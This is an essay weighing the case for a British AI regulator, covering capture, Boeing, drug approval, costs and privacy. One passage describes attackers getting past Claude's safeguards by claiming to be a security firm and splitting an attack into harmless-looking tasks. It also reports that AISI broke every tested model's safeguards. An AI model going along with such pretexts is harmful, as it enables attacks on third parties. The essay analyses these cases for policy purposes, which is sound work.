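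Few critics of regulation deny these harms, but they disagree with its supporters about where to act. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Because the danger depends on facts outside the model, they think rules about the model are misdirected. They would put most defences where the harm happens, such as in email filters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they add that restricting access to models concentrates power in a few companies, and that making society more resilient is safer.

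Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has made a similar argument. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), he argued for regulating the great majority of AI "at the point of use", because officials can most easily act there.

A case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 supports both sides. A group that Anthropic believed was working for the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers told Claude they worked for a security company, and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did much of the work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Anthropic's staff noticed the pattern across the accounts, closed the accounts and warned the targets. Each target's own defences could detect only the part of the operation aimed at it.

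The critics are therefore right about models but less persuasive about services, where the company can see how each account behaves. A regulator that measured how quickly the company closes abusive accounts would be regulating use. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour better reporting of incidents, so they mainly object to licensing and limits on access. Their argument remains strong for open-weight models, and it has some force against Anthropic's example because a few of the intrusions succeeded before the company intervened.

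### Companies that ask for rules

Misuse also costs developers money, through lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers. A bank, for example, may drop a supplier whose model helps people steal from the bank's customers. If these pressures were strong enough, a developer would protect third parties out of self-interest.

Developers' good intentions do not seem to be enough to prevent misuse. The sixteen companies that made promises to the White House could document, on average, only about half of what those promises required. Grok's safety team stayed tiny for most of 2025, although xAI had good reason to expect that users would try to use Grok to digitally undress people. A developer pays for each reviewer it hires, but most of the harm those reviewers prevent would fall on people outside the company.

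Some companies nevertheless ask for regulation that could hurt them. Anthropic's chief executive has called for compulsory testing, and Burnham told MPs that some people at the leading developers had said intervention was needed. One innocent explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone but be unwilling to accept the disadvantage of following it alone.

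Other companies have resisted, or changed their minds. Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to American senators in 2023, but in May 2025 he told them requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the country's lead in AI. That July Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". In August investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

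None of this proves bad faith. Altman may have changed his mind because Chinese competitors had improved, a reason many people outside the industry would accept. But it does suggest that the public shouldn't rely on companies to keep supporting regulation once it no longer serves their interests. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says more bluntly in its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that companies must not be free to unleash dangers they can't control.

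### Whether existing law is enough

The argument that Britain needs no AI regulator predates ChatGPT. ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* quotes an earlier inquiry's conclusion that regulators should each adapt to AI in their own sectors. In 2024, MPs again said the sectoral approach was right, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

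Narayan defended this position in February 2026, in evidence published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that a company has the same responsibilities under privacy and equality law whether it uses AI or a simpler statistical method. He also said that ministers can act when the law doesn't cover a specific harm, and that they had done so when they found that the Online Safety Act missed some chatbots and asked Parliament for the power to include them.

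This approach draws on regulators' knowledge of their own sectors without waiting for a new statute. It also spares a business from answering to two authorities for the same conduct.

But Narayan's answers that afternoon also exposed its weaknesses. When Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, asked for the government's analysis of gaps in AI regulation, he said he had not seen a single analysis that covered everything. He could not say whether regulators outside his own department had looked for gaps. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a dangerous system before anyone used it, he could point only to legal conditions on automated decisions, and said that most regimes check compliance afterwards. He was also worried that offenders would automate faster than the authorities.

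A minister who has not seen a full list of the gaps in existing law is poorly placed to say that it is enough. The minister had softened his position by September, and in October the government proposed new powers to test AI companies.

A law can also apply without anyone using it. Sarah Russell, an MP and specialist equality lawyer, told Narayan in the December 2025 debate that she knew of no British cases on the kind of algorithmic bias that worried her. Either the bias is rare or its victims don't know that an algorithm rejected them. Scam victims have the same problem when they cannot tell which model wrote the email.

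Britain already has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Regulators warned MPs that new powers alone would not solve their problems, and asked for more money and closer cooperation. In evidence on the UK Parliament website, a witness said education regulators have no explicit remit over technology in schools.

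Giving more money to the 13 existing regulators might do more good than creating a fourteenth. But expertise in testing models is expensive to duplicate. If each regulator hired ten specialists at £150,000 a year, the total would be £19.5 million a year, and the 13 teams would spend much of their time testing the same few models. A shared team of 40 would cost £6 million. This is a good argument for a shared testing institute, but whether that institute or any other body should have the power to punish developers is a separate question.

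The most important gap for misuse is narrower than any of these. No British regulator has the job of checking whether a chatbot's developer acts on its own fraud alerts. Parliament could give Ofcom that job by amending one Act. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making AISI independent but argues against turning it into a regulator. So existing law is not enough, but its gaps do not by themselves justify a new regulator.

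### What officials know

A regulator improves on a developer's judgement only if it can judge for itself. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their ignorance ask the dominant technology companies for help, and these companies have a stake in the answer.

AISI is the best evidence that a government can do better. Narayan told MPs that it had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025. In a report that month, AISI said its experts had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. They also found that this was getting harder. Breaking one model's safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as long as breaking those of a model released six months earlier. Readers have more reason to believe these findings from AISI than they would from a developer.

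Speed is a more serious problem. The government promised legislation on the most powerful models in the King's Speech of July 2024, and more than two years later no bill had appeared, as Rijo points out. The human rights committee recommends that legislators pass a statute of general principles once and leave the details to codes that a regulator can revise. That would speed up rule-making but not investigations, and neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had finished its Grok case after ten months.

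### Capture

Even a knowledgeable regulator may come to serve the companies it oversees, which is known as regulatory capture. In the classic version, established companies welcome strict rules because the rules keep out competitors. The R Street Institute argues that incumbents can charge more or gain market share by raising their rivals' costs, and fixed compliance costs burden small rivals the most.

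In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) looked for regulatory capture in American AI policy. They define capture as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, a bad law that companies did not influence is not capture, and neither is a good law that they lobbied for.

The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, and people from American, European and British civil society. Nobody currently employed by a developer of general-purpose models took part. The researchers asked interviewees what companies wanted from AI policy, showed them a list of ways to influence it,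 and asked which ones mattered most.

| Form of influence | What it involves | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 of 17 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting particular research | 10 of 17 |
| Information management | Choosing what officials get to see | 9 of 17 |

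Most interviewees feared regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most did not think companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI.

These findings are useful but limited. The researchers found some interviewees through their own contacts, and the list of mechanisms may have prompted some answers. The counts measure how many experts were worried, not how often companies succeed. The interviews took place before anyone was enforcing a law on general-purpose AI in America, Britain or the EU, so they are weak evidence of how a working regulator would behave.

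*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know. However, it did not cover private meetings, and industry groups hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues.

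A third study, the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, used a looser test and reached a gloomier result. It describes 249 cases fitting patterns of capture in 100 news stories about four AI events between 2023 and 2025. One of the most common patterns was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. That claim is sometimes true, so counting it as a sign of capture assumes part of what the researchers would need to prove.

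Groups other than technology companies might also capture a regulator. Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, any of whom could press a central regulator for protection. A lawyers' association, for example, might ask it to treat cheap legal advice from a chatbot as misuse. Ball considers such pressure at least as worrying as lobbying by technology companies, which have seldom sought rules to keep out competitors.

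Capture is a weaker argument against having a regulator than it first appears, because without one the developer decides for itself, which is roughly what a captured regulator would allow. A captured regulator is worse than none if it keeps out safer or cheaper competitors, or if its approval reassures people who would otherwise have been careful. Size thresholds reduce the first danger. A speaker in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) wanted compulsory tests for the riskiest models and no rules that shut out small companies, and those aims are compatible. False reassurance is harder to prevent, as the experience of American aviation shows.

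### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. At Boeing, an FAA office of roughly 45 people supervised about 1,500 of these employees.

The 737 MAX had new software that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In its original safety assessment, Boeing said the software could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Engineers later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and some FAA staff assessing the aircraft never learned of the change. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

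In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that, without a repair, the design would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's roughly 45-year lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

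A House of Representatives committee later criticised the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied had perceived undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve such employees and forbids managers to interfere with them.

Opponents of an AI regulator can fairly say that the FAA, an experienced agency with strong legal powers, approved a dangerous aircraft. Supporters can reply that the FAA failed where it relied on the manufacturer's judgement instead of its own. The wider safety record favours the supporters. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person, although the FAA delegated work throughout that period.

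The lesson about delegation applies well to AI. The best experts on a model work for its developer, and engineers can alter a model after examiners have seen it, much as Boeing altered its software. Private certifiers paid by developers, or auditors who report to a company's own board, could face the same pressure as Boeing's authorised employees. A regulator could reduce the danger by choosing some tests itself and requiring the developer to report every significant change.

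Aviation's safety record is much weaker evidence that an AI regulator would work. A plane crash is impossible to hide, and investigators can usually find out which part failed. Most victims of AI misuse never learn which model was involved, so an AI regulator would have far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes. AI developers also face thousands of users who deliberately try to misuse their models, a problem aircraft designers don't have on that scale.

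The grounding of the 737 MAX is a more hopeful comparison. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash and European regulators followed a day later, while the FAA waited until 13 March, three days after the crash. Because several regulators had their own powers, it was harder for one captured agency to decide the outcome alone. Having several regulators could provide the same protection with AI if the others could run their own tests.

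### The cost of waiting

Drug approval is the best-studied example of regulation that prevents harm by making people wait. Its most famous success was blocking thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence from 1960 until the danger became known, so the drug never went on general sale in the United States.

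In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new medicines work. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had since fallen by more than half, and that patients had lost more than they had gained from the requirement. Other researchers objected that the number was falling in other countries too.

A later study with better data examined a 1992 law that charged drug companies fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting medicines sooner, and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that the FDA approved under the faster system and later withdrew. The gain was therefore at least two and a half times the loss. The study measures the value of speeding up a slow review, and it does not imply that patients would be better off with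 no review. It also leaves out harm from dangerous drugs that stayed on the market.

Regulators have an incentive to be too slow. When an official approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and their families appear on television, but people who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it could have saved them. An AI regulator would face the same pressure, because the public would blame it for an attack that used a model it had approved, but not for a flaw in a hospital's software that a delayed model could have found.

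A regulator's design still makes some difference. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several systems of oversight, finds the least strain at the FDA, and attributes this to the strength of the institution. It also warns that extra layers of oversight stop helping once no layer can check a system better than the others can. Examiners can usually still find a model's weaknesses by attacking it, but they may not keep that advantage.

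The drug studies show that delay comes from requiring a product to be approved before sale. A regulator could require developers to close fraudulent accounts, and enforce this with inspections and fines, without delaying a model's release.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. Delaying all of that by a month would cost about £3.2 billion, but a regulator would delay only the newest models. Suppose 2 per cent of the gain depends on those models. A month's delay would then cost about £63 million. Suppose also that the regulator costs £100 million a year to run.

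One argument for an independent regulator is the money it could save. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted about £1.2 billion of payment fraud in 2024. If AI plays a part in a fifth of that fraud and the regulator prevents a quarter of the AI-related share, it saves £60 million a year. If it also cuts the yearly chance of a £50 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, it saves another £100 million a year on average.

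| Yearly effect (£ million) | Inspections and fines | Inspections, fines and approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | −100 | −100 |
| Delay | 0 | −63 |
| Fraud prevented | +60 | +60 |
| Lower risk of disaster | +100 | +100 |
| **Total** | **+60** | **−3** |

These numbers are invented, except for the £38 billion and the fraud total. The table understates the benefit of approval, which would presumably reduce the risk of disaster further. If approval cut the chance of disaster to 0.7 per cent, it would be worth another £50 million and the total would be positive again. The table also leaves out what companies spend on compliance.

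Even so, in this example the savings from preventing everyday fraud would not cover the regulator's cost. Supporters have to base part of their case on preventing rare disasters, whose probability nobody can estimate with much confidence, or harms that are hard to express in money, such as fake intimate images.

### Privacy and speech

A regulator that punishes developers for failing to detect criminals gives them a reason to monitor every user. Michael Geist has warned that pressure to report users would expose innocent people to police investigations. There would be many such people because criminals are a small share of users, so even an accurate detection system would flag many who had done nothing wrong. In the United States, the free-speech group FIRE argued in 2025 that the Constitution protects what chatbots write, and on that view an order about a chatbot's answers would be censorship.

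A regulator could also limit surveillance. Companies already scan conversations under rules they write themselves, and an inspector could check how long they keep the records and how many harmless users their staff investigate. For fraud, the regulator could base companies' duties on the number of messages an account sends, which staff can check without reading the messages. This would not work for someone quietly planning a shooting, because violent intent appears only in the conversation.

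A regulator's power to demand records could also be abused for political ends. An administration that retaliated against a critic, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case, could use the regulator's files against a chatbot's users as well as its developer. The law could guard against this by keeping ministers out of individual cases and requiring a judge's approval to read conversations. People who doubt that these safeguards would survive a hostile government have good reason to oppose creating the files.

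### Models from other countries

Most of the best models come from American and Chinese companies beyond Britain's jurisdiction, as the business committee acknowledges. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, fears that strict rules would lead developers to withhold their best models from Britain. A British regulator would also have little power over downloadable Chinese models, the best of which are only a few months behind the leading models.

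A British regulator can fine a foreign company that sells a chatbot in Britain, or restrict its sales there. The threat works only if the company would rather follow the rule than leave the British market. A large developer would be unlikely to leave over a 48-hour limit for closing fraudulent accounts, but it might leave over a six-month wait for approval. The objection is therefore much stronger against licensing than against supervision of services.

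Refusing to regulate would not secure Britain's access to advanced models either. Britain had no AI regulator, yet the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records Byrne saying in July that the United States had delayed British access in the preceding weeks.

### Facts and values

Rough (2026), a Commons Library researcher, notes in *AI safety* that people still disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Much of this disagreement is about factual questions, which have right answers even if nobody knows them yet. Reynolds and Byrne disagree about whether developers would abandon the British market. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences at the point of harm to work better than restrictions on models, and Anthropic's executives expect compulsory testing to be worth its costs. Two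 other factual questions are how much fraud a developer would prevent under a legal duty and how much of that fraud would move to another model.

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about approval before release, which loses £3 million a year. Suppose they also agree that it would spare 3,000 people a year from appearing in fake intimate images. Approval is then worthwhile to anyone who values sparing each victim at more than £1,000. A third person may refuse to put a price on this and say that people who never agreed to bear a risk have a right to protection even when the costs exceed the benefits.

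Privacy divides people in the same way. Even if everyone agreed that reading a million private conversations would prevent one murder, some would readily choose to read them and others would find that intolerable.

Ball would let government-authorised private bodies set the standards, while the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a public regulator. They disagree partly about which would work better, but also about values, specifically whether a company's customers, its shareholders or the voters should have the final say over a technology that affects them all.

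Even accusations of regulatory capture mix factual questions with value judgments. An outcome counts as capture only if it goes against the public interest, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, ranging from preventing harm to encouraging innovation. Evidence of who lobbied for a weak rule may therefore not prove capture to someone who thinks the rule should be weak. British ministers face a similar difficulty. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the government is struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Better forecasts would help it decide how far to go, but choosing which risks to address also means choosing whose losses matter most.
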